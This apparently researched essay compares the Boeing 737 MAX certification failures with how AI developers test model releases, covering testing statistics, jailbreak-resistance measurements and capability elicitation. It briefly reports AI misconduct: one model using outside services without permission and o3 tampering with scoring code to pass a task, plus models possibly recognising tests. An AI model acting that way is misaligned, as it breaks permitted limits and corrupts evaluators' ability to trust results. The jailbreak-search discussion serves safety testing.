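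Most of what is publicly known about how the FAA approved MCAS comes from the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The FAA set up this panel of specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, and chose FAA members who hadn't worked on the MAX. The panel found that Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, similar to its use on a military tanker Boeing already made. Flight tests then showed that the MAX behaved unacceptably at low speed close to a stall, the point at which the wings lose lift, so Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds.

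Boeing's safety assessment covered Revision C of the MCAS requirements, which applied only to high speeds. Revision D extended them to low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The panel found no documented safety analysis of the software after Revision C. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case, so it saw no need to revise the assessment.

Boeing also relied on pilots to correct MCAS if it went wrong. FAA guidance for test flights often allowed one second to recognise a fault and three seconds to react to it. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds the stabiliser would move just over one degree, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. A pilot who took eight seconds would face about 2.2 degrees of movement. The Joint Authorities Technical Review couldn't find any study that supported the guidance. A NASA study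 of working airline pilots had found much longer times, even for faults the pilots expected. Boeing also assumed that repeated false activations were no worse than one, because the crew would restore the aircraft's balance after each.

On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 crashed shortly after take-off from Jakarta, killing 189 people. The FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November that told crews which procedure to follow, and the MAX kept flying. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) gives both death tolls.

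The panel used preliminary accident reports from investigators in Indonesia and Ethiopia. Both crashes appeared to involve an interaction between the angle-of-attack system and MCAS, and both crews reacted more slowly than Boeing had assumed. Maintenance might also have contributed to the Lion Air crash. In its review of the redesigned aircraft, the FAA (2021) listed the use of a single sensor and the repeated MCAS commands as the first two safety issues.

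### Where the review failed

The 737 MAX's certification took about four years and eight months, more than nine times as long as GPT-4's six months of testing. Extending MCAS to low speeds was a late change, but Boeing had made it by about early 2016, roughly a year before approval. The Joint Authorities Technical Review said Boeing and the FAA followed the changed product rule, which it thought worked well for separate changes but handled their combined effects badly.

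The sensor fell outside the review because Boeing hadn't changed it since the previous generation of the 737 and none of the new features affected it. But MCAS depended on it, so an old kind of sensor fault could now cause MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down. The panel recommended that reviewers also look at areas "affecting a change".

Boeing had an analysis of failures across several systems. For the angle-of-attack sensors, it considered only the worst combination, in which the aircraft lost one sensor while the other gave false readings. Boeing already rated that combination as catastrophic, so it didn't update the analysis when it added MCAS. The analysis never covered false readings from just one sensor, a less extreme failure on paper that MCAS had made far more dangerous.

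Nobody assessed the changes as a whole either. Boeing reused parts of the previous model's safety assessment without evaluating them enough, and its descriptions of MCAS were scattered over several documents. FAA staff did ask whether the changes together might call for more pilot training. Boeing replied that there was no precedent for such an assessment and that the guidance didn't require one, and the FAA accepted this on 26 January 2016. Around the same time, the description of MCAS was removed from the draft operating manual for pilots.

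The FAA was poorly placed to notice. It had 45 people, 24 of them engineers, to oversee about 1,500 at Boeing who did certification work on its behalf. It initially kept the review of the MCAS safety documents for itself but later delegated it to Boeing. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

It is harder to say whether Boeing cut corners. Investigators for the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure named production pressure as one of five main factors, JURIST reported. *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) says the final report, written by the committee's Democratic majority staff, also blamed "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The international panel also saw signs of undue pressure on the Boeing staff who acted for the FAA. But Boeing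 said it left the safety assessment unchanged because of a technical judgement about which speeds mattered, and that judgement might have been just as wrong without a deadline.

Another year of the same review would probably not have prevented the crashes, because the review still would not have covered the single sensor. A much shorter test, in which test pilots flew a simulator with one failed sensor and a late crew response, might have prevented them. However, Boeing's engineering simulator didn't reproduce the force needed to turn the manual trim wheel, so even this test might have made recovery look too easy.

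### What the reform law changed

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical features, including systems that can move the flight controls without direct input from the pilot. It also stops the FAA from delegating approval of critical design features before the agency has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond. For derivative aircraft, it directs the FAA to make sure that reviewers consider proposed changes at the level of the whole aircraft.

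The first two provisions address information scattered across Boeing's paperwork and assumptions the FAA hadn't questioned. The third had not changed the wording of 21.101 by August 2026, when the eCFR text still required manufacturers to prove compliance for "the change and areas affected by the change". The only amendment listed since the crashes, from February 2024, concerned fuel efficiency. The FAA can also change its practice through guidance, so reviewers may no longer work as they did in 2016.

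### How the case applies to AI releases

An incremental AI release resembles a derivative aircraft because the developer relies partly on results from an earlier version. Developers set their own triggers for full testing, which determine how much to examine again, as the changed product rule does in aviation. The errors in the MAX review have fairly close counterparts in AI testing.

| 737 MAX | Possible AI counterpart | Check that would catch it |
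|---|---|---|
| The review left out an old sensor on which new software depended | Testers skip an old tool or filter because only the model is new | Test the new model together with its tools and filters |
| Boeing extended MCAS after assessing its safety | The developer trains the model further after the main tests | Repeat the tests on the version it will release |
| Boeing assumed that pilots would react within four seconds | The developer assumes that users will stop an agent before it does harm | Measure how often and how quickly users step in |
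| Analysts considered only the worst combination of sensor faults | Testers concentrate on the most extreme misuse | Include ordinary failures that a new ability makes worse |
| Documents described MCAS in pieces | Separate teams test ability, refusals and honesty | Have one group judge the results together |

GPT-6.1 Astra shows why a new model needs testing together with its tools. It used outside services without permission, but these may have been the same ones available to its predecessor, so a review of the services alone might have found nothing new. In November OpenAI wrote that it now judges at each stage whether its protections together are sufficient for the model's abilities and access. If the company carries this out as described, it is the kind of whole-system assessment that the MAX lacked.

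The third counterpart is the easiest to overlook. A safeguard that relies on a person reading each reply may work well for a chatbot but fail for an agent that takes hundreds of actions while its user does something else, even if the safeguard is unchanged. An old test of whether users notice bad answers would then be as poor a guide as the three-second reaction time, which dated to at least 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly.

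In one respect, the case for reviewing only the changes is weaker for AI than for aircraft. Engineers can often show that a new engine doesn't affect a door latch. But further training can alter any of a model's parameters, and nobody can yet list in advance the behaviours that won't change. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended assuming that a change affects the whole aircraft until the manufacturer shows otherwise, and this seems a more natural starting point for a model.

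Partial review also saves less time for AI models than for aircraft. Certifying an aircraft from scratch can take years, whereas a developer can run its full automated test suite on an updated model in days. Saving time is therefore a poor reason to rerun only some of the automated tests, though it remains a reason to limit expert studies.

### Who has made the comparison

Barkett and colleagues compare AI developers directly with Boeing in a paper on the normalisation of deviance, the process by which an organisation gradually accepts a risky practice because nothing has gone wrong yet. They argue that frontier developers write, run and enforce their own safety tests, much as Boeing employees did certification work for the FAA, and that each release without a disaster makes it harder to demand more of the next one. They want every new generation of models to have its own safety evidence,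 independent of how earlier models fared in use.

The panel's finding that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule supports their main claim, that an organisation can complete every required procedure and still fail. They chose the MAX, the *Challenger* space shuttle and the Three Mile Island nuclear accident because investigators had documented them thoroughly, but they acknowledge that these cases don't show how often such drift ends in failure. Many organisations under the same pressures may never have had an accident.

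*Certified Safe* (2024) compares developing a frontier model to developing a new airplane, and proposes that a regulator approve frontier AI at several points in development. That comparison suits a large new training run, but frequent updates now make up most releases, and derivative certification is a closer match for them. A proposal that copied only the process for new aircraft would miss the part that failed with the MAX. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes outside audits of AI companies, cites both the House investigation and the 2020 law.

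A related proposal is to use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) notes that they are already common in aviation and nuclear power and recommends them for frontier AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that the justification for using them in AI explicitly relies in part on this record in other industries. The record would carry over only if AI developers could produce comparable evidence.

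In September 2026 OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that they would be difficult to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". This caution is reasonable, but it weakens the argument that a model needs less testing when it is only a small step from the last one. If new complexity emerges as models become more capable, evidence about the previous model becomes outdated sooner than evidence about an unchanged aircraft part.

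### Where the comparison breaks down

The FAA had too few engineers, but Boeing still needed its approval before selling the MAX, and the agency could ground the aircraft afterwards. No US agency has equivalent powers over AI releases, so developers need no certificate to release a model. Barkett and colleagues treat self-certification as a cause of the MAX disaster and as the normal way of governing frontier AI.

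Aviation also has numerical standards for failure. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the MCAS failure classified as "hazardous" had to have a probability of no more than one in ten million. The safety assessment multiplied the system's probability of failure by one in a thousand, a figure for the probability of certain flight conditions, so a system failure rate of one in 10,000 would have met the target. The panel objected that this wasn't a standard use of the one-in-a-thousand figure. Without it, the system would have had to be 1,000 times as reliable.

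Developers have no such target for a model that exceeds its permissions or deceives a user, and they would struggle to check one by testing. If a model shows no failures in n independent trials, its true failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A clean result in 300 conversations shows only that the rate is probably below 1%. To support a claim that the rate is below one in ten million, testers would need about 30 million clean trials that resembled real use, and the result could still be meaningless if the model recognised the trials.

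An airliner's use is also more stable than an AI model's. Trained pilots fly people and cargo between airports, while customers may use the same AI model for therapy, security code and chemistry. Even so, Boeing wrongly assumed that MAX pilots would be experienced on the previous 737. Some airlines bought the MAX as their first 737, and the first officer on the Ethiopian flight had gone straight to it as a new pilot.

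Average failure rates are less reassuring for AI misuse than for aircraft parts, because a sensor fails by accident, while someone trying to misuse a model looks for a chance to do the most damage. If a filter fails for one wording in 10,000, an attacker can keep trying until they find it and then share it with others.

AI developers can withdraw a hosted model quickly, which is a clear advantage. OpenAI suspended access to its long-task model in July 2026 after finding failures that its tests had missed, whereas airlines flew the MAX for more than four months after the first crash. This helps only if the developer notices the problem and is willing to act, and a developer can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

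## Diminishing returns from longer testing

Nearly five years of certification didn't reveal the flaw in the 737 MAX, because nobody looked in the right place. Cases like this suggest another argument for short testing, which doesn't depend on faster software or small steps between models. Testers find the common failures early and little in the last weeks of a long programme, so a developer loses little by skipping those weeks. If this is right, some of GPT-4's six months of testing added little safety even in 2023.

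Statisticians, ecologists and software testers have studied this pattern for decades, and their formulas help to show when the argument holds.

### The chance of missing a flaw

Suppose a flaw appears in a fraction p of a model's conversations. If testers run n conversations, and each is an independent trial, the chance that they never see the flaw is

(1 − p)^n

A flaw that appears on average once in 10,000 conversations has a 37% chance of not appearing in a test of 10,000 conversations. Tripling the test to 30,000 cuts that chance to 5%. The table gives the same calculation for other flaws and shows how often each would appear in a service with 10 million conversations a day.

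| How often the flaw appears | Chance that 10,000 trials miss it | Chance that 30,000 trials miss it | Appearances a day in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 5% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 74% | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 97% | 10 |

The longer test makes a large difference only for the flaw that appears once in 10,000 conversations. Testers would have found the more common flaw anyway and will probably still miss the rarest one. In general, extra trials mainly help testers find flaws that occur about once in the number of trials already run.

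Developers can take only limited comfort from this, as the last column shows. A flaw that a test of 30,000 conversations would miss 97% of the time would still appear ten times a day after release.

If testers see no failures in n trials, they can use the formula to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate p. Setting (1 − p)^n to 5% gives n × p of about 3, so the limit is about 3/n. This is known as the "rule of three".

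*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applied this reasoning to eight sets of test prompts. StrongReject has 313 prompts, so a model that misbehaves on one prompt in 1,000 has a 73.1% chance of passing without a failure. A clean result on a set of 520 prompts shows only that the failure rate is probably below 0.57%. A clean result on the largest set, with 2,100 prompts, lowers that limit to 0.14%. Testers would need about 3,000 prompts to keep the one-in-1,000 model's chance of passing below 5%.

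Software can run 3,000 prompts quickly, and a developer can write them before the model is ready, so a short release cycle does little to justify using only 313. But the prompts have to differ enough to count as independent trials.

### Failures of a kind nobody has seen

The formula above concerns one flaw at a time. Testers also need to know how much remains that they haven't found, and the Good–Turing estimate addresses this. Its authors were the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who according to Good developed it during the Second World War while breaking Enigma codes, as *STADS* (2018) recounts. The estimate is

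U = f₁ / n

where n is the number of trials, f₁ is the number of kinds of result that appeared exactly once, and U is the probability that the next trial will produce a kind that hasn't appeared before.

This works because a trial whose kind of result appeared only once would have been new to someone who had seen only the other trials. That is true of f₁ of the n trials, so f₁/n is a natural guess at the chance that the next trial will produce a new kind of result.

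For example, testers hold 10,000 conversations with a model and sort the failures by kind. Six kinds appear once each, and the others appear several times. Conversations without a failure count as one very common kind. The estimated chance that a new conversation contains a kind of failure the testers never saw is 6 in 10,000, or 0.06%. If the model then has 10 million similar conversations a day, about 6,000 will contain such a failure.

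Six is a small count that could easily have been three or ten by chance, so the daily figure could be anywhere from about 3,000 to 10,000. The mathematical guarantee is much weaker. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a theorem which implies that an estimate from 10,000 samples is within about five percentage points of the truth at least 95% of the time. The real error is usually much smaller, because the theorem has to hold for every possible mix of kinds. Still, a developer that wanted a guarantee of 0.06%, and not just an estimate, would need far more data.

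The estimate also doesn't account for severity. It counts a garbled date and instructions for a weapon as one kind of failure each, even though the weapon instructions might justify months of further testing.

### How quickly discoveries fall off

With one more assumption, the example also shows what a longer test would find. Suppose failures are spread evenly over levels of rarity, so that about as many kinds appear once in 100,000 conversations as once in 10,000. The number of kinds seen exactly once then stays at about six as testing continues, and only n grows. If testers hold 10,000 conversations a week, the number of new kinds they find in week t is about

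6 × ln(t / (t − 1))

This gives about four new kinds in the second week and fewer than two in the fourth. By the 26th week, the end of a six-month programme, testers would find roughly one new kind every four weeks.

| Testing so far | Conversations | Failures a day of kinds not yet seen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| 4 weeks | 40,000 | 1,500 |
| 26 weeks | 260,000 | 230 |

In this example, the diminishing-returns argument is partly right. Testing in weeks 2 to 4 would expose the kinds of failure responsible for 4,500 of the 6,000 daily failures, while testing in weeks 5 to 26 would expose kinds responsible for about 1,270. A developer that stopped after four weeks would get most of the benefit, provided it fixed what the testers found, but one that stopped after a week would miss much more.

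The calculation doesn't require the 260,000 conversations to take 26 weeks. A developer with enough computing power could run them all in a few days if it could also sort the failures that quickly.

### Evidence from software testing

Marcel Böhme, a software researcher, noticed that testers face the same problem as ecologists counting the species in a forest, who find the common species on the first day and fewer new ones on each later day. His STADS framework applies the ecologists' statistics to fuzzing, in which a computer feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that even when nothing has crashed, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input will do something new gives an upper limit on the chance that it will expose an error, because a first error would itself be something new.

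In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) measured diminishing returns in finding bugs across almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. With twice as many machines, they found the same bugs in half the time. But each additional bug found in a given time could require about twice as many machines as the one before.

In their imaginary example, Google fuzzes its software on 25,000 machines for a month and finds nothing new. It then uses 2.5 million machines for a month and finds five critical bugs, which it fixes. They estimate that an attacker who ran the same fuzzer on 250 million machines for a month would find at most five more.

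For AI testing, this result supports part of the maturing-pipeline account. Software that runs tests 20 times faster can reproduce the old programme's findings in a twentieth of the time. The speed helps much less with finding new failures. A 20-fold increase in trials is a little over four doublings, so at one new failure per doubling, it would reveal about four more.

The comparison isn't exact because a misleading answer is often harder to notice than a crash. Böhme and Falk also assumed that machines could share their discoveries instantly, so their estimate of the resources needed is optimistic.

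*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examined how much testing it would take to show that software was safe enough to fly an aircraft, with no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Running one copy until it failed would take about 1.1 million years, and running 10,000 copies until one failed would take 114 years.

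Fixing bugs during testing doesn't solve the problem. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, one program's chance of failing on a given input was about 11% after programmers had removed two bugs and 0.08% after they had removed six. Butler and Finelli extended that trend and calculated that the program would need 23 bugs removed to be safe enough, and that finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. For a much slower system that received one input a minute, finding the last bug that had to be removed would still take 42 years, even if testers could run the system 1,000 times faster than in real use.

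Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, concluded that the reliability society asks of critical software is often higher than anyone can demonstrate. In 2011, they recalled that a required failure probability below one in a billion per hour had prompted the paper. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for critical software but notes how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability that way.

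No AI developer claims one-in-a-billion reliability, and a modest claim needs much less testing. About 3,000 trials without a failure could support a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000 conversations. Six months of testing can't prove that a model will never do something catastrophic, even if the model passes every test. For the rarest and worst failures, critics and developers both have to rely on other evidence, such as whether safeguards would stop the harm if the model failed.

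### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Testers can learn more from a test than the number of failures. A prompt that a model refuses 100 times may still succeed on the 500th attempt, and testers can estimate each prompt's small probability of success. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used the highest of these probabilities to predict how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set would be to succeed. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, and they tested the company's own models with prompts about dangerous chemical and biological substances.

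In one study, researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the worst case among 90,000. For misuse, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the test sizes they tried. The method needs only a hundredth of the prompts, but a factor of ten is a wide margin. A forecast of one in 1,000 would count as accurate whether the true rate was one in 100 or one in 10,000.

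Underestimates matter most because they make a model look safer than it is. The method underestimated the worst case 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Jones and colleagues also found that the combined risk could be high even when no single prompt was likely to work, because an attacker can keep trying weak prompts until one succeeds.

Such forecasts could justify a shorter test. A developer that needs to know what would happen in 90,000 attempts might get a usable answer from 900. But Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, while popular models receive billions of requests a day. They also drew the small and large sets of prompts from the same source, and acknowledged that real attackers may adapt their prompts to the model.

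### Users who attack the model

All of these calculations assume that people use the model much as the testers did. This may be roughly true of ordinary users, at least if testers draw on real conversations, but it isn't true of attackers.

Because attackers share wordings that work, one that appears in one conversation in a million before release may appear in thousands a day afterwards.

Attempts aren't independent either. Someone who gets a refusal learns from it and changes the next message, so the chance of success can rise with each attempt. The formula (1 − p)^n uses the same p for every attempt.

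Failure probabilities also change as attackers invent new techniques and developers give models new tools after release. Ten thousand conversations without a failure in August may be weak evidence of how a model will respond to attacks in November.

A better measure for misuse is how many expert hours it takes to defeat a model's safeguards. In December 2025, UK AISI published this figure for two leading systems released six months apart. The experts looked for a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across many harmful requests. They needed 10 minutes on the earlier system because it still had a publicly known weakness. The later system took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as much effort, and they had to invent a new attack.

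A government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, presented this as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations. Two systems are limited evidence for such a general claim, and both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. UK AISI found much weaker protection in other areas and on some other recent systems, and universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

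As these hours show, progress in a search for jailbreaks can come suddenly, unlike the smooth curve in the earlier example. An expert may find nothing for six hours and then find a method that defeats most of the protection. If UK AISI had stopped its second test after six hours, it would have reported no universal jailbreak. A search that finds no jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that the protection holds, unless it lasts much longer than a good attack usually takes to find.

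The rule of three can be adapted to testing time. If experts search for an attack for t hours without success, and their chance of success is the same in every hour, they can be 95% confident that finding one takes at least t/3 hours on average. A developer would need about 21 hours of failed attempts to claim, with that confidence, that a system would withstand 7 hours of expert effort on average.

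Better safeguards therefore require longer tests. Suppose a week of testing gives one expert 40 working hours. If an attack takes 7 hours to find on average, the expert will almost certainly find one. If safeguards improve by another factor of 40, raising the average to 280 hours, the expert has an 87% chance of finding nothing. That result would support only a claim that attacks take at least about 13 hours to find on average. The developer would need far more expert time to show how good its new safeguards were, which is an argument against shortening this part of the testing as models improve.

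### What a new method or tester adds

Discoveries fall off within a single method, because its easiest finds come first. A different method has its own easy finds.

People searching for security flaws get diminishing returns. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow* (2016) examined "bug bounty" programmes, in which companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and found that a person's chance of finding another bug in the same programme fell sharply with each find. Rising rewards didn't make up for the drop. Each researcher searches within the limits of their own skills and habits, so the paper recommended encouraging researchers to move between programmes.

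For AI testing, this suggests that three testers with different backgrounds working in parallel for one week would often find more than one tester working for three weeks. The advantage would shrink if each tester spent the first few days learning how to use the model.

New tools have a similar effect. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* cites OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library in which researchers still find flaws after a decade of continuous automated analysis. As a security vendor, AISLE has an interest in claiming that better tools find more flaws, but the claim is consistent with Böhme and Falk's results, which apply only to running the same fuzzer for longer.

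A new method can also find rare behaviour with far fewer prompts. By the rule of three, testers need about three million random prompts to be fairly sure of seeing a one-in-a-million behaviour. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) instead approaches such behaviour in stages, each about a tenth as likely as the one before, and tests the method on ten open-weight models and two frontier ones. Six stages would reach one in a million, and if each took 1,000 prompts, testers would need 6,000 in total. The behaviours it measures, such as extremely long answers, come in degrees, so testers can tell when they are getting closer. The method would be much harder to apply to a behaviour that is either present or absent, such as telling a particular lie.

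A developer could use forecasts to decide when to switch methods. Jones and colleagues tested this on a choice between two AI models that wrote attack prompts, one of which was more capable but needed more computing. Their forecasts identified the better use of the remaining computing 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that was more often the better choice. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

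A change of method or reviewer also revealed the failures that OpenAI's tests had missed in its long-task model and that Anthropic's assessment had missed in Claude Opus 4.6.

### When to stop

A developer that wants to measure an average score can often stop very early. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a tool that ends a test when the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. According to *Knowing When to Stop*, the tool removed between 57% and 97% of the 2,000 planned trials in a test of 200 tasks with ten attempts each, leaving about 60 to 860, and the overall conclusions matched those of the full run. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues) also argues for replacing fixed test sizes with stopping criteria suited to the test's purpose.

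Tests for dangerous abilities are harder to shorten because one success in 200 attempts may be what the test is meant to find. UK AISI's tool therefore requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, so the largest reductions in testing are unlikely to apply where safety depends most on the result.

A search for unknown failures needs a different stopping rule. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) studies how long a developer should audit a new model on user conversations before the total probability of unseen failures is small enough. A team that checks the estimate every day and stops the first time it looks low will sometimes stop when it is low only by chance. Ordinary confidence limits assume that the team fixed the number of trials in advance, so the paper develops a limit that stays valid however often the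 team checks.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), a paper on machine learning in small sensing devices, suggests a stricter condition by counting situations that the data cover too thinly as well as those the data miss entirely. An AI developer could likewise require several test conversations of each kind before treating that kind as understood.

Developers also have to choose how much risk to accept. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* weighs the cost of running more tests against the cost of responding to the flaws they would have found. If another week of testing costs $500,000 and has a 10% chance of finding a serious failure, it pays for itself when that failure would cost more than $5 million after release. Delay costs an AI developer money, but other people may suffer much of the harm from a failure, so a developer that counts only its own costs will stop testing too early.

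Suppose a developer decides in advance to accept no more than 100 failures a day of kinds not seen in testing, across 10 million daily conversations. The Good–Turing estimate of the rate of such failures then has to fall to 0.001%. If six kinds of failure have still appeared only once, that takes 600,000 test conversations, which is 60 weeks at 10,000 a week or six days at 100,000 a day. A developer with the computing and reviewers for the faster pace could justify a release after a week of testing. If it had reached only 200,000 conversations by the planned date, it would have to wait under its own rule.

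Knowing how many new kinds of failure a developer found each day would help outsiders judge its decision to stop testing. One developer might find 9, 5, 2, 1, 0, 1 and 0 new kinds over seven days, and another might find 4, 5, 4, 6, 5, 4 and 5. Both would report a week of testing. The first has a reasonable case for stopping, and doing so on the planned release date wouldn't by itself mean it had cut corners. The second is still finding about five new kinds a day, so it can't appeal to diminishing returns unless the failures are trivial.

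Even the first developer's flat curve applies only to the methods it used. Failures can also stop appearing because the model has learned to recognise the tests, or because an AI judge overlooks the failures that remain. Before stopping, the developer could check by spending a day or two with a new tester or a new method. If that turns up nothing new, the case for stopping is much stronger.

GPT-4's testers reportedly found dangerous capabilities only after two months. If they had found little in the first month, a rule based only on the rate of discovery might have ended testing too soon. It is unclear from press accounts whether the testers succeeded by continuing with the same methods or by trying new ones. If they used new methods, a shorter programme that switched to them sooner might have found the same capabilities in weeks.

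## The time it takes to bring out a model's full abilities

GPT-4's testers may have taken two months to find dangerous capabilities because they were still learning how to bring them out. Critics of shorter testing say this work, called elicitation, takes calendar time that faster software can't save. If testers do it badly, the model's score comes out too low, and a low score on a dangerous ability lets a release go ahead.

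### The steps

METR has published an example procedure, though it hadn't yet run all of it and described its advice as informed guesses. Evaluators set aside some tasks for the final score and use the rest for practice, then follow roughly these steps.

1. Set up the model. They train it at least to follow instructions and use tools, and give it a scaffold, the part of the harness that supplies prompts and tools and manages long tasks.
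2. Run the practice tasks.
3. Read the transcripts and sort the failures. Some are "spurious", meaning that the set-up caused them. For example, the software cut off the instructions, or the model refused on ethical grounds. Others look like real limits, such as misunderstanding a difficult technical idea. There are also trade-offs, where a fix for one task would cause trouble on another.
4. Fix what they can by changing prompts, repairing tools or training the model further, which can also remove refusals.
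5. Run the practice tasks again, and repeat until they have dealt with every major kind of failure, or with the five most important kinds if new ones keep appearing.
6. Run the final tasks, correct any spurious failures, and write down why the model failed in each remaining case.

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) warns that a low score can reflect incidental failures instead of a lack of ability, which is the reason for sorting failures. Suppose a model passes 40 of 100 tasks, and 42 of its 60 failures are incidental. Fixing those 42 could raise its score to 82.

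Refusals can hide an ability completely. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini describes a test on making biological weapons. The versions that OpenAI planned to release refused every question about operational planning. "Helpful-only" versions, which OpenAI had trained not to refuse, scored above 20% on each of the five stages of making a weapon. In a separate test of fixing laboratory procedures, only the helpful-only o3 with web browsing scored above the median expert's 42%. Testers who had left refusals in place or not added browsing would have placed o3 below the median expert.

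### What more machines can't shorten

A thousand copies of a model can attempt tasks at once. But testers can't fix a failure before they have seen it, and they don't know whether the fix worked until they run the tasks again. The rounds therefore have to follow one another, and the total time is roughly

T = k × (r + d + f)

where k is the number of rounds, r is the time to run the tasks, d is the time to read and sort the failures, and f is the time to fix them. If each part takes a day, six days of access allow two rounds. If extra machines cut r to a quarter of a day, a round still takes two and a quarter days, and six days still allow only two full rounds.

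Extra machines also can't make r shorter than the longest single attempt. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that together had the same budget of tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Ten attempts did better on average, but on FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all did worse with ten. That comparison used only 12 problems, so the differences may be due to chance. If they are real, testers need long attempts to see what the newest models can do, and they can't divide a long attempt among machines.

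Software can help with the other two parts. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) used a program called Docent to search transcripts for problems that were infeasible to find by hand, such as agents ignoring instructions. AI models can also write scaffolds. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), models that built scaffolds for other models used a median of five trial evaluations, and running more brought no clear benefit. If these methods work in safety testing, k and f could both be small.

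However, that study had strong models build scaffolds for weaker ones, and the gains shrank as the weaker model improved. A developer testing its most capable model usually has no stronger one to build its scaffolds. Dangerous abilities are also harder to score than ordinary benchmark tasks, so an AI builder may get less useful feedback from each trial.

### METR's tests of o1-preview and o3

METR had six days to test o1-preview in September 2024. According to *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025), o1-preview and o1-mini struggled to use tools and respond to feedback in a basic scaffold. When they advised other agents in an optimised scaffold, they performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model at the time.

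METR reported that a small amount of work on the scaffold had raised performance substantially and that many of the remaining failures looked fixable, so it couldn't confidently set an upper limit on the models' abilities. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) adds that METR had far fewer resources for these tests than its own example protocol called for.

This is strong evidence for the critics, because METR's access ended while its fixes were still raising scores. But METR's results don't show how much higher the scores would have gone. The o1 models were also OpenAI's first reasoning models, so scaffolds designed for earlier models may have worked poorly with them. Elicitation might take much less time for a model that resembles its predecessor.

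OpenAI says METR's work on o3 and o4-mini in 2025 lasted 15 days. OpenAI's summary gives a time horizon of about an hour and a half for o3 and an hour and a quarter for o4-mini. Both models outperformed every other public model and exceeded METR's projections from past trends. But according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR wrote that it had tested o3 "in a relatively short time" and only with simple scaffolds, and that it expected higher scores with more effort.

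METR also had to check whether o3's successes were genuine. It found attempts to cheat in about 1% of runs. One task was to speed up an operation on a graphics chip, and o3 tampered with the scoring code in 5 of 24 runs.

Despite these gaps, METR didn't think its results showed that o3 posed significant catastrophic risks. An incomplete measurement can be good enough if the model is far below the dangerous level, so the important question is how much higher the score could go.

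### Gains from larger budgets and better tools

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at UK AISI, gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 much larger token budgets than published tests usually allow. They also let the models submit several answers. The table shows the average gain from the usual budget to the larger one. Where usual budgets varied, the table uses the highest as the starting point.

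| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (coding) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

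The two coding-related tests gained little partly because their usual token budgets were already large. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that success rates on such tasks rose by about 25% when UK AISI raised the budget from one million tokens to ten million. A developer that tested with a million tokens would have missed that gain.

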